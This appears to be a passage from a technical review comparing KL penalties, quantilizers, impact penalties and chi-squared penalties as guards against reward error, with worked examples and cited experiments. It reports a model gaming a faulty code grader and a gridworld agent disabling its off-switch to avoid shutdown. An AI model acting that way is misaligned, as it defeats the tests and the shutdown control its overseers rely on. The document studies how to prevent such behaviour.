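A strong KL penalty also limits how much the agent can reduce the probability of harms that the proxy correctly penalises. With β = 0.217R, even an action with the lowest possible reward becomes at most 100 times rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that lowering the probability of bad outputs below the tilted policy's level must reduce the penalised reward.

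Staying near a base distribution may still be much better than not doing so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, for any amount of information, there is some proxy with which an agent softly held near a base distribution outperforms today's level. The second result shows only that such a proxy exists, so a designer can't use it to work out how much a given KL protects.

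### How reinforcement learning and best-of-n use KL

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve of gold score against KL to each method, in terms of d, the square root of the KL:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the curves and depend on the size of the proxy. According to the formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at 4 times the KL where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. A developer who knew the safe KL for one method would therefore not know it for the other.

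Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also reach a given KL in different ways. Best-of-n stays near the original model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the last, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of the change in the policy may be unrelated to reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

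Within reinforcement learning, KL predicted the gold score well. Changing the penalty coefficient didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at that KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited the experiment, replacing reinforcement learning with tilting applied directly to stored answers. The peak gold score grew with the amount of preference data in almost the same way under best-of-n and tilting, and with the smallest proxy, the same formula explained about 99% of the variation for both methods. This suggests that much of the 2022 difference came from how reinforcement learning moves through policies, not from the KL penalty's ideal solution, although the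 two methods could reach similar peaks at different KLs.

### Tests from 2026

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalising large density ratios more heavily helps, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, whereas limiting KL does not. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small proxy and judged it with a stronger reward model.

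To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs, so it would not affect a quantilizer or best-of-n. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under penalties of order 2 to 10. The same pattern appeared when they trained a policy to find meaningless token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly.

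These results fit the theory, but Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for every order, so the same policy gets an equal or larger penalty at a higher order. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty's size rather than its shape.

Another experiment shows a KL penalty working well against a common exploit. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader that accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error. They compared an ordinary KL penalty with one that measures the model's divergence under its default prompt instead of the prompt used for training:

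| Method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

With a coefficient of 0.05, both penalties nearly eliminated the hacking, but the ordinary one also removed most of the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference in accuracy is less certain than the drop in hacking. Even so, how much useful learning a KL penalty allows seems to depend on where developers measure the divergence as well as on the coefficient.

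*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularization did better than a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. The method steers training towards policies where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the reward, because the proxy tends to be more accurate there. If that holds up, two policies with the same KL divergence from the base model can differ in how accurate their proxy scores are.

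These experiments measure frequent failures, and they mostly compare penalties at equal coefficients rather than at equal KL. A reported hacking rate of 0.0% is consistent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so the claim about rare disasters still depends on the mathematical argument.

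## The case that impact weights are a different quantity

A KL budget and a cap on the density ratio both limit how far an agent's choices depart from a distribution over choices. Researchers who favour impact penalties care about what those choices do to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, accept that quantilizers can help prevent side effects, but object that they provide no way to measure them. In *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts, Alexander Turner asks where the base distribution would come from and how anyone would know it is safe to sample. Turner also warns that when an agent is already powerful, a larger share of its plans could be catastrophic. The quantilizer's bound is then less reassuring, because it is 1/q times the base distribution's rate of harm, which has risen.

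### A penalty on states

Most impact penalties fit the general form from Lindner and colleagues, in which the agent receives at each step

R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

where R is the reward that the designer specified, λ is the impact weight, s is the current state, b is the baseline state and d measures how far apart the two states are.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of the weight λ with two examples of irreversible actions. One robot can save a little time by walking through a vase, and another has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty is larger than the gain from the shortcut but smaller than the gain from the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette, however much the designer wanted it.

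The baseline could be the agent's starting state, but this gives the agent a reason to undo changes that other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (simulated worlds made of squares), agents with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The baseline could also be the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, some agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to break, because it would have broken without them. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. It still relies on inaction being safe, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

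### Relative reachability

Relative reachability, the deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. To compute it:

1. For every possible state, work out how reachable it is from the baseline state, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Do the same from the current state.
3. Wherever the second number is lower, record the difference. Ignore any increases.
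4. Average these losses over all the states.

In one example, an agent moves around a room that is three squares wide and two deep. The agent starts in the top left square, its goal is in the top right, and a vase stands between them. Stepping onto the vase breaks it. The agent can be in any of the other five squares while the vase is intact and in any of the six once it is broken, so the room has 11 possible states. At the start, the agent can reach all of them.

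If the agent steps onto the vase, it can never get back to the five states with an intact vase. The reachability of each falls from 1 to 0, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it steps down to go round the vase, it can still reach all 11 states and the deviation is 0.

Suppose each move reduces the reward by 1 point. The short route takes two moves and the long one takes four, so breaking the vase saves 2 points. The agent takes the long route if 0.45λ is greater than 2, so λ must be above about 4.4.

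In these figures, a state counts as reachable if the agent can get there eventually. Krakovna and colleagues also test a discounted version, in which states that take longer to reach count for less. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. That measure failed in a gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of the way, because every push was irreversible but only some wedged the box in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent chose a push that kept the box out of the corner.

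### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the list of reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. These need not have anything to do with the task. For a single auxiliary goal, the agent receives

R(s, a) − (λ / Q(s, ∅)) × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Q(s, a) is the maximum discounted auxiliary reward the agent could collect starting with action a in state s. With several auxiliary rewards, the designer averages the penalties.

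This example uses the first step in the same room, with a discount of 0.9 per time step. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each time step that begins with the vase intact. Another gives a reward of 1 for each time step that begins with the agent in the bottom left square.

| | Do nothing | Step onto the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the intact-vase goal | 10 | 1 | 10 |
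| Value for the bottom-left goal | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| Average relative change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.056 |

Stepping onto the vase changes the first value by 90% and the second by 10%, so the penalty is 0.5λ. Stepping down doesn't change the first value and raises the second by 11%, so the penalty is 0.056λ. This harmless step is penalized because AUP counts gains as well as losses.

Dividing by Q(s, ∅) matters because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. If the designer doubled both auxiliary rewards, every value in the table would double but the relative changes would stay the same. Without the division, the penalty would also double, making the same λ twice as strict. The division is undefined when an auxiliary value is zero, as it is for the intact-vase goal once the vase is broken. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a version that divides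 the sum of the changes by the sum of the values for doing nothing. In this example it gives 9.81/18.1 = 0.54 for stepping onto the vase, so the choice of how to divide also slightly changes what a given λ means.

*Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's account of his gridworld experiments, explains why the penalty counts gains as well as losses. In one level, the agent would be switched off after two turns unless it disabled its off-switch. Disabling the switch increased its ability to pursue almost any goal, so an agent penalized only for losses disabled it. Penalizing gains prevented this, provided that the comparison looked several steps ahead. With that change and five random auxiliary goals, AUP passed every level. By contrast, the agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but is penalized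 only for negative changes.

A more basic objection is that these are the agent's prospects, and people care about their own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point to distinguish its own method, which protects the recipients of an agent's actions. Turner argues that an agent that breaks nearby objects usually limits its own future as well, but he concedes that harm on the other side of the world may not change the agent's auxiliary values.

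### What the weight measures

Under relative reachability, λ is the reward subtracted when the agent loses access to every state, with a fraction subtracted when it loses access to only some. Under AUP, λ is the reward subtracted for a 100% average change in the auxiliary values. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly penalizes the rate of harm relative to a reference action, such as choosing a less invasive treatment over surgery. Its weight is an amount of outcome per unit of harm rate. None of these definitions depends on how often anyone usually takes the action.

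The example room shows how far this can separate λ from the KL settings. Suppose nine in ten people take the short route and break the vase, and treat the choice of route as a single action:

| Agent's behaviour | KL from human behaviour (nats) | Relative reachability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Always breaks the vase | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Always goes round | 2.30 | 0 |

A KL penalty favours breaking the vase, and an impact penalty favours going round it. If only one in ten people broke the vase, the two KL figures would swap while the impact figures stayed the same. To convert λ into β, a designer would therefore need to know both what people usually do and what each action changes, and the conversion would hold only for that task.

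I think this shows that no general conversion exists between λ and β when the base distribution is ordinary behaviour. A different base distribution might still turn an impact penalty into a divergence. One reader of *Reframing Impact* proposed the reverse approach of defining impact as the largest density ratio between the agent's plans and the plans people would have used without the agent.

Lindner and colleagues also note a formal similarity, which is that λ, like β, can be read as the Lagrange multiplier on an implied constraint. But λ measures how much the optimal objective value would improve if a limit on impact were loosened slightly, while β measures the improvement from loosening a limit on divergence.

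### How behaviour changed with the weight

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each gridworld. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and kept the weight with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a function that reflected the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a function would have little need for an impact penalty, so these experiments compare penalties at their best weights but offer little help with finding a weight in practice.

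*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) has the clearest data on λ. It tested AUP in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas. The reward ignored existing green patterns, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed them. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 points to the score.

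The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict its auxiliary value, then trained on the penalised reward for 3.9 million steps while λ rose gradually to its final level. This study's formula omits the division by Q(s, ∅), so its λ is on a different scale from the λ in the formula above.

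| Final λ | Side-effect score | Reward | Side effects per point of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |

A λ of 0.1 nearly halved the side effects and reduced the agent's reward by only 2%. Raising λ above 0.1 reduced reward faster than it reduced side effects, so most of the extra safety came from the agent doing less, and at λ = 5 it stopped moving.

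The same weight also gave different amounts of protection in different tasks. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings on one task and reused them on three others. Side effects fell to 28% of the unpenalised level in the first task, but only to 39%, 63% and about 75% in the others. Changing the auxiliary rewards had an even larger effect. With λ still at 0.1, going from one auxiliary reward to eight cut the agent's reward from 30.9 to 0.2. This surprised the researchers because additional auxiliary rewards had helped in the smaller gridworlds.

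More recent work on impact weights is mostly small in scale. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) trained gridworld agents to learn reusable skills, such as fetching a tool, and penalised each skill for changing anything other than its target. They divided λ by the range of each variable, so that the penalty for changing any one variable was at most λ. In one world, the agent had to collect treasure from a patch of mud without leaving a trail of more than four muddy squares. Agents failed with no penalty, did better as λ rose, and did slightly worse when it was too large. The researchers used λ = 10 with two of their learning algorithms and λ = 2 with another, even though the worlds and the penalty were the same.

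### Why a safe weight can be hard to find

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can then go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, because the range of useful weights may be very narrow.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a useful plan has reward r₁ and impact d₁, a harmful plan has a larger reward r₂ and a larger impact d₂, and doing nothing has neither. The agent chooses the useful plan only when

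(r₂ − r₁)/(d₂ − d₁) < λ < r₁/d₁

The agent chooses the useful plan only if the impact weight λ falls within a certain range. If λ is too low, the agent prefers the harmful plan, and if λ is too high, it does nothing. For example, if the useful plan earns a reward of 11 with an impact of 1, and the harmful plan earns 100 with an impact of 10, λ has to be between 9.9 and 11. If a designer starts at 16 and halves it to 8, the agent goes from doing nothing to carrying out the harmful plan. If the harmful plan's proxy reward were 120, no λ would work, because that plan would then earn more reward per unit of impact than the useful one.

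Bounding the reward makes a safe λ easier to find. If no plan can earn more than 1, and the useful plan earns 0.4 with a tenth of the harmful plan's impact, the highest safe λ is at least six times the lowest, so repeatedly halving λ from a high value is sure to reach the safe range. But this relies on the impact measure scoring harmful plans much higher than useful ones, and Lindner and colleagues describe cases where it would not. In one, a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste. The reaction with the least waste may produce mostly toxic waste, so a high λ shuts the plant down and a low one still risks poisoning the surroundings.

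### Turner's unit of impact

In a 2018 post under the name TurnTrout, Turner proposed a natural unit for the penalty. The agent has access to a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, and the penalty for making that paperclip is one unit of impact. The designer then chooses a whole number N and has the agent maximise

utility − penalty / (N × unit)

so λ is 1/(N × unit). Utility in this proposal always lies between 0 and 1. A plan with an impact of more than N units therefore scores below zero, and the agent would rather do nothing. In effect, the designer sets a budget in paperclips.

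In one of Turner's examples, N is 1, the unit is 0.5, and a person is 95% likely to switch the agent off. Disabling the off-switch changes the agent's attainable values by 0.95, so the penalty is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. No plan can gain that much utility, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If the agent shuts itself down, the penalty is only 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

An agent could cheat by making paperclips seem more impactful, so Turner adds a penalty of 1.01 for any action expected to increase the unit. The designer must still choose N. Turner suggests starting small and raising it slowly, but admits that nobody would know which new plans a larger N allowed until they tried it. He also sees no way to find the lowest workable and safe level automatically without bringing in human values.

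The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all of Turner's stated requirements for an impact measure except that it should be a natural concept. Since utility never exceeds 1, an agent with this penalty would never do anything. Shah doubted that any measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent be useful. In the Game of Life experiments, the agent with λ = 0.1 kept nearly all of its reward, which partly addresses the worry about usefulness, but half of the side effects remained. The agent with λ = 5 did nothing, as it would have under Shah's constant penalty.

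Krakovna later agreed with part of this criticism. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values. The host had asked how a measure could distinguish a deliberately caused hurricane from any other change in the weather, except by how much people care about the difference.

### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati choose an acceptable rate of harm and let λ adjust as the agent acts, rather than trying to find the right λ in advance. λ rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one. If the baseline action is harmless and every other action carries some penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action once λ exceeds a certain level. They use this to prove that the long-run rate of harm ends up no higher than the chosen rate, although it need not fall to zero.

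They compared this method, which adjusts λ, with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2 in a gridworld where the agent had to avoid trampling wildlife that was common in summer and scarce in winter. Both methods caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable λ earned more reward, 70 against 62. In a sample winter run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the agent with the adjustable λ visited 36. No single weight suited both seasons, even though the grid and the impact measure were the same all year.

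The weights also varied between two text-based adventure games with the same targets. With a 15% target for avoidable ethical violations, λ peaked at an average of 0.49 in one game and 0.71 in the other. A designer using this method specifies a rate of harm, and λ is whatever number produces that rate in that setting. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

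## The case that every setting is an allowance for reward error

An impact weight and a KL coefficient may serve the same purpose even if no general rule converts one into the other. On this view, a designer uses any of the settings to state how wrong the reward might be. The method determines which kinds of error the designer allows for, and the setting determines how large they can be. The agent then chooses the policy that does best under the worst of those errors.

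Let V be the true reward and e = U − V the proxy's error, which is positive where the proxy overrates an action. For any policy P,

E_P[V] = E_P[U] − E_P[e]

If the designer knows only that the reward error e belongs to some set, the guaranteed true reward is E_P[U] minus the largest value that E_P[e] takes over the set. That largest value acts as a penalty on the policy. Doubling every error in the set doubles the penalty, so the penalty is the size of the set multiplied by a fixed measure of the policy. Different sets lead to penalties on density ratios, KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and impact.

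### Hidden costs with a limited average

Taylor described quantilizers this way in a post about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once they optimise it. LessWrong's *Quantilization* index dates the post to January 2016, about three months after Taylor's post on the cost bound.

Suppose the proxy is fairly accurate on ordinary behaviour, so that the average size of its error under the base distribution is at most k:

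E_p0[|U − V|] ≤ k

An adversary who wants to hurt the agent will never make V higher than U, because that would help the agent and use up some of the allowance. The error is therefore a non-negative cost with a base average of at most k. As shown earlier, such a cost does most damage when all of it falls on the action with the largest density ratio, so

guaranteed true reward = E_P[U] − k × (largest value of P(a)/p0(a))

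This is the earlier objective with a coefficient of η = k on the ratio, and a quantilizer maximises it. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing for a reward of 0, so the agent should quantilize only if the guarantee is positive.

The allowance refers to base behaviour, so the people who supply that behaviour must not already be gaming the proxy. Participants in an online discussion of quantilizers considered teachers whose pay depends on test scores. If every teacher already exploits the tests as much as they can, the average error may not be small, and picking from the highest scorers offers little protection.

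### When imitation or plain optimisation wins

Carey generalises the problem to a robust reward problem, in which true performance is the explicit reward U plus an unknown implicit reward I, and the agent also has demonstrations. The demonstrations are k-adequate if I averages at least −k over them. Taylor limits the average size of the error, whereas Carey limits its average after benefits and harms have cancelled. In the earlier example, where the hidden effect was +100 for half of all ordinary actions and −100 for the other half, Carey's k would be 0 and Taylor's would be 100.

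The two conditions agree if I can never be positive. If I is never below some −c but has no upper limit, quantilizing loses its advantage, because the adversary can put a harm of c on every action the quantilizer takes and balance the average with large benefits on actions it never takes. The quantilizer then gets E_Q[U] − c, which is no better than taking the top-scoring action and accepting the same loss.

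In the three-action example, with base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the top action guarantees 2 − c and imitation guarantees 0.11 − k. If k is 0.1 and c is 1, optimising has the better guarantee, at 1 compared with 0.01 for imitation. If c is 5, imitation is better, because its guarantee is still 0.01 while the guarantee from optimising falls to −3. The same k can therefore justify quantilizing, imitating or optimising, depending on the shape of the set.

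Carey also warns that many methods for maximising a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the demonstrations choose a single best action. If actions vary continuously, each action has a base probability of zero, so an adversary can make the chosen one arbitrarily harmful without changing the average harm under the base distribution.

### Errors that a KL penalty covers

The upper limit derived earlier for KL budgets holds for any function of the action, including the error:

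E_P[e] ≤ β × KL(P‖p0) + β ln E_p0[exp(e/β)]

Suppose the designer allows only errors for which the last term is zero or negative, meaning that exp(e/β) averages at most 1 under the base distribution. The expected loss is then at most β × KL, which is the usual KL penalty. The loss reaches that limit when

e(a) = β × ln(P(a)/p0(a))

because exp(e/β) is then the density ratio, which averages 1.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set and the worst error in it, and does the same for a wider family of divergences. It also proves that a policy earns at least its penalised objective under every reward in the set. The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.

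In the three-action example at β = 0.5, the worst errors for the tilted policy are −0.37, 0.63 and 1.63. Subtracting them from the proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 leaves 0.37 for every action, which is the maximum of the penalised objective found earlier. The adversary has made the agent indifferent between its actions, so no change of policy would help against it.

The worthless action has a negative error, meaning the adversary raised its reward. This follows from the condition on exp(e/β), which forces the adversary to offset large overestimates with underestimates elsewhere. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld where an agent gains 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the rewards for moving towards the water.

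### Errors with a limited spread

For the chi-squared penalty, suppose the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most s under the base distribution. Because the mean is zero, subtracting 1 from the density ratio changes nothing:

E_P[e] = E_p0[(P/p0 − 1) × e] ≤ s × √(chi-squared)

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average product of two quantities by the product of their root-mean-squares. The worst error is proportional to the density ratio minus 1.

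The table compares the worst errors for the same tilted policy, which takes the three actions with probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26.

| Allowance | Error on reward 0 | Error on reward 1 | Error on reward 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost k = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| KL coefficient β = 0.5 | −0.37 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation s = 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

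The sets differ most in how badly the proxy may overrate a rare action:

| Base probability of the action | Largest error, average cost k | Largest error, standard deviation s | Largest error, KL coefficient β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100k | 9.9s | 4.6β |
| 1 in a million | 1 million k | 1,000s | 13.8β |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion k | 1 million s | 27.6β |

A designer who relies on a KL penalty assumes that the proxy's worst overestimates grow only with the logarithm of an action's rarity. That assumption explains the weak protection against rare disasters described earlier, since an unbounded proxy may overrate a one-in-a-million action by far more than 13.8β.

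### Errors built from chosen functions

Impact penalties result from a set that doesn't mention the base distribution. Suppose the true reward differs from the proxy by a combination of chosen auxiliary functions f₁, f₂ and so on, with unknown coefficients between −λ and λ. When the agent compares an action a with doing nothing, the error in the comparison is the sum of each coefficient times fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(∅). The adversary sets each coefficient to λ or −λ, whichever hurts, and the loss is

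λ × Σ |fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(∅)|

When the functions are attainable values, this is the AUP penalty before scaling. In the room with the vase, stepping onto the vase changes the two auxiliary values by a total of 9.81, so the loss is 9.81λ. The usual scaling gives each goal its own limit and reduces the loss to the 0.5λ found earlier.

Relative reachability can also be read as an allowance for reward error. Suppose the proxy omits the value of being able to reach each of the room's 11 states, and that this value is between 0 and λ/11 per state. Because it can't be negative, only lost access is penalized, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 5λ/11. Whether a penalty should count gains as well as losses then depends on whether the omitted part of the reward could be negative as well as positive.

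The match is exact for an agent that picks a single action. If the agent randomises, the worst coefficients may differ between actions, but AUP penalises each action as if the same coefficients were worst for all of them. The set of allowed reward errors is also an odd way to describe anyone's doubts about a reward, because Turner's random auxiliary goals were not guesses about what the designer had forgotten.

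### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a definition of reward hacking on the chi-squared case. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the behaviour the designers have in mind. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But an agent that optimises average speed stops on the on-ramp, so the highway flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.

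Their definition uses the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair (a situation and the action taken in it). A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the pairs the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy receives less true reward than the base policy.

This allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong where the base policy never goes. Laidlaw and colleagues reject two earlier definitions as too strict. Under one, a proxy is safe only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward. The other bounds the proxy's error by a constant everywhere.

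Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned, and write G_V for the gain in true reward and G_U for the gain in proxy reward. Their main theorem states that

G_V ≥ (1/r) × [G_U − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared)]

where the chi-squared divergence is between the two occupancy measures and the policy visits only pairs that the base policy visits.

To prove the theorem, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them u and v. The difference u − r × v has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r², so it is an error with limited spread s = √(1 − r²). The chi-squared bound then gives G_U − r × G_V ≤ √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared), and rearranging gives the theorem.

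The agent should therefore maximise its proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. As the proxy improves, the coefficient falls slowly at first, from 0.95σ at r = 0.3 to 0.87σ at r = 0.5, and then faster, to 0.44σ at r = 0.9 and 0.14σ at r = 0.99.

The factor 1/r seems to promise larger gains from worse proxies, but a low correlation also raises the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most

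√(chi-squared) × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r

which rises with r. A 10% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so it can't have a guaranteed gain above 0.46 standard deviations at r = 0.3 or 1.88 at r = 0.9.

With a normally distributed proxy, that quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations of proxy reward in a single decision. At r = 0.9, the penalty is 1.31, which leaves a guaranteed true gain of about 0.50. The guarantee is negative when r is below 0.81. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples where some policy would improve both rewards but no policy has a positive guarantee.

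Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

r × G_U − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared − G_U²)

Subtracting G_U² leaves only the part of the policy's departure that the proxy doesn't explain. For the same quantilizer, the guarantee rises from 0.50 to 0.52 at r = 0.9, and from −1.69 to −1.23 at r = 0.5. Both formulas are positive under the same condition, G_U > √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared), so the exact version certifies the same policies as the earlier theorem.

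### What the penalty did in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in the traffic simulation and four other environments. One agent set lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that ignored political downsides. Another gave insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy that put the price of insulin ahead of the patients' health. For a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model and the true reward was an 8-billion-parameter one. In a gridworld, a robot watering tomatoes got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to it.

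For each penalty, the table gives the median true reward over five seeds at the best of several coefficients, and higher is better. For the chatbot, a whole reply is one action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy measures are the same.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
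| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its base policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat the base policy in all five environments. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task.

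Chi-squared's advantage over KL is less clear. When the researchers measured occupancy over states alone, KL gave the best pandemic result, at −10.24. For the chatbot, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL seeds. When a separate AI judge compared the chatbots with their base model, the chatbots won a median of 52.8% of comparisons under chi-squared and 51.5% under KL. The lowest seed won 52.0% under chi-squared but only 11.9% under KL, so chi-squared's main benefit for the chatbot may be reliability.

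Liu and colleagues trained agents on their exact worst case in the same five environments. These agents had higher worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method and were competitive on true reward. Part of the difference arose because the earlier method, as Liu and colleagues found, had undertrained the neural network it uses to estimate density ratios, so its agents still visited pairs that the base policy never visited. Training the network more reduced these visits.

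Liu and colleagues also tried a smaller set of possible true rewards, each a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, with unknown weights. Agents trained on this set did best when the true reward used those features. Their advantage shrank when the true reward used features missing from training, while agents trained on the larger set lost little. Allowing for fewer kinds of error therefore helps only if the designer has chosen the right kinds.

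### One form but several units

The numbers k, β, s and λ all measure how wrong the reward might be, but they measure different things about the error. The number k is an average cost, s is a standard deviation, β sets how fast overestimates may grow with rarity, and λ is an amount of reward per unit of an auxiliary function. Two hidden harms show that no fixed exchange rate connects even the three that use the base distribution:

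| Hidden harm | k needed | s needed | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, from 1 action in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | more than 1.1 |
| 1,000, from 1 action in a million | 0.001 | 1 | more than 72 |

Both harms need the same k, but the rarer one needs 10 times the s and about 67 times the β. Converting one allowance into another requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

The view that every setting is an allowance for reward error fits fixed limits less well than it fits penalty coefficients. A designer who sets a quantile size q or a KL budget B hasn't stated an allowance. The implied allowance is the matching penalty coefficient, which depends on the task. If the budget is too loose to constrain the policy, the implied allowance is zero, even if the designer distrusts the proxy.

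The common form is also very permissive. A penalty is convex if a mixture of two policies never incurs more than the average of their penalties, and every convex penalty is the worst case over some set of reward errors. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this connection as standard. A designer who disliked semicolons could penalise them and describe the penalty as an allowance for a reward that overrates semicolons. Fitting the form is therefore weak evidence that a method guards against errors anyone expects.

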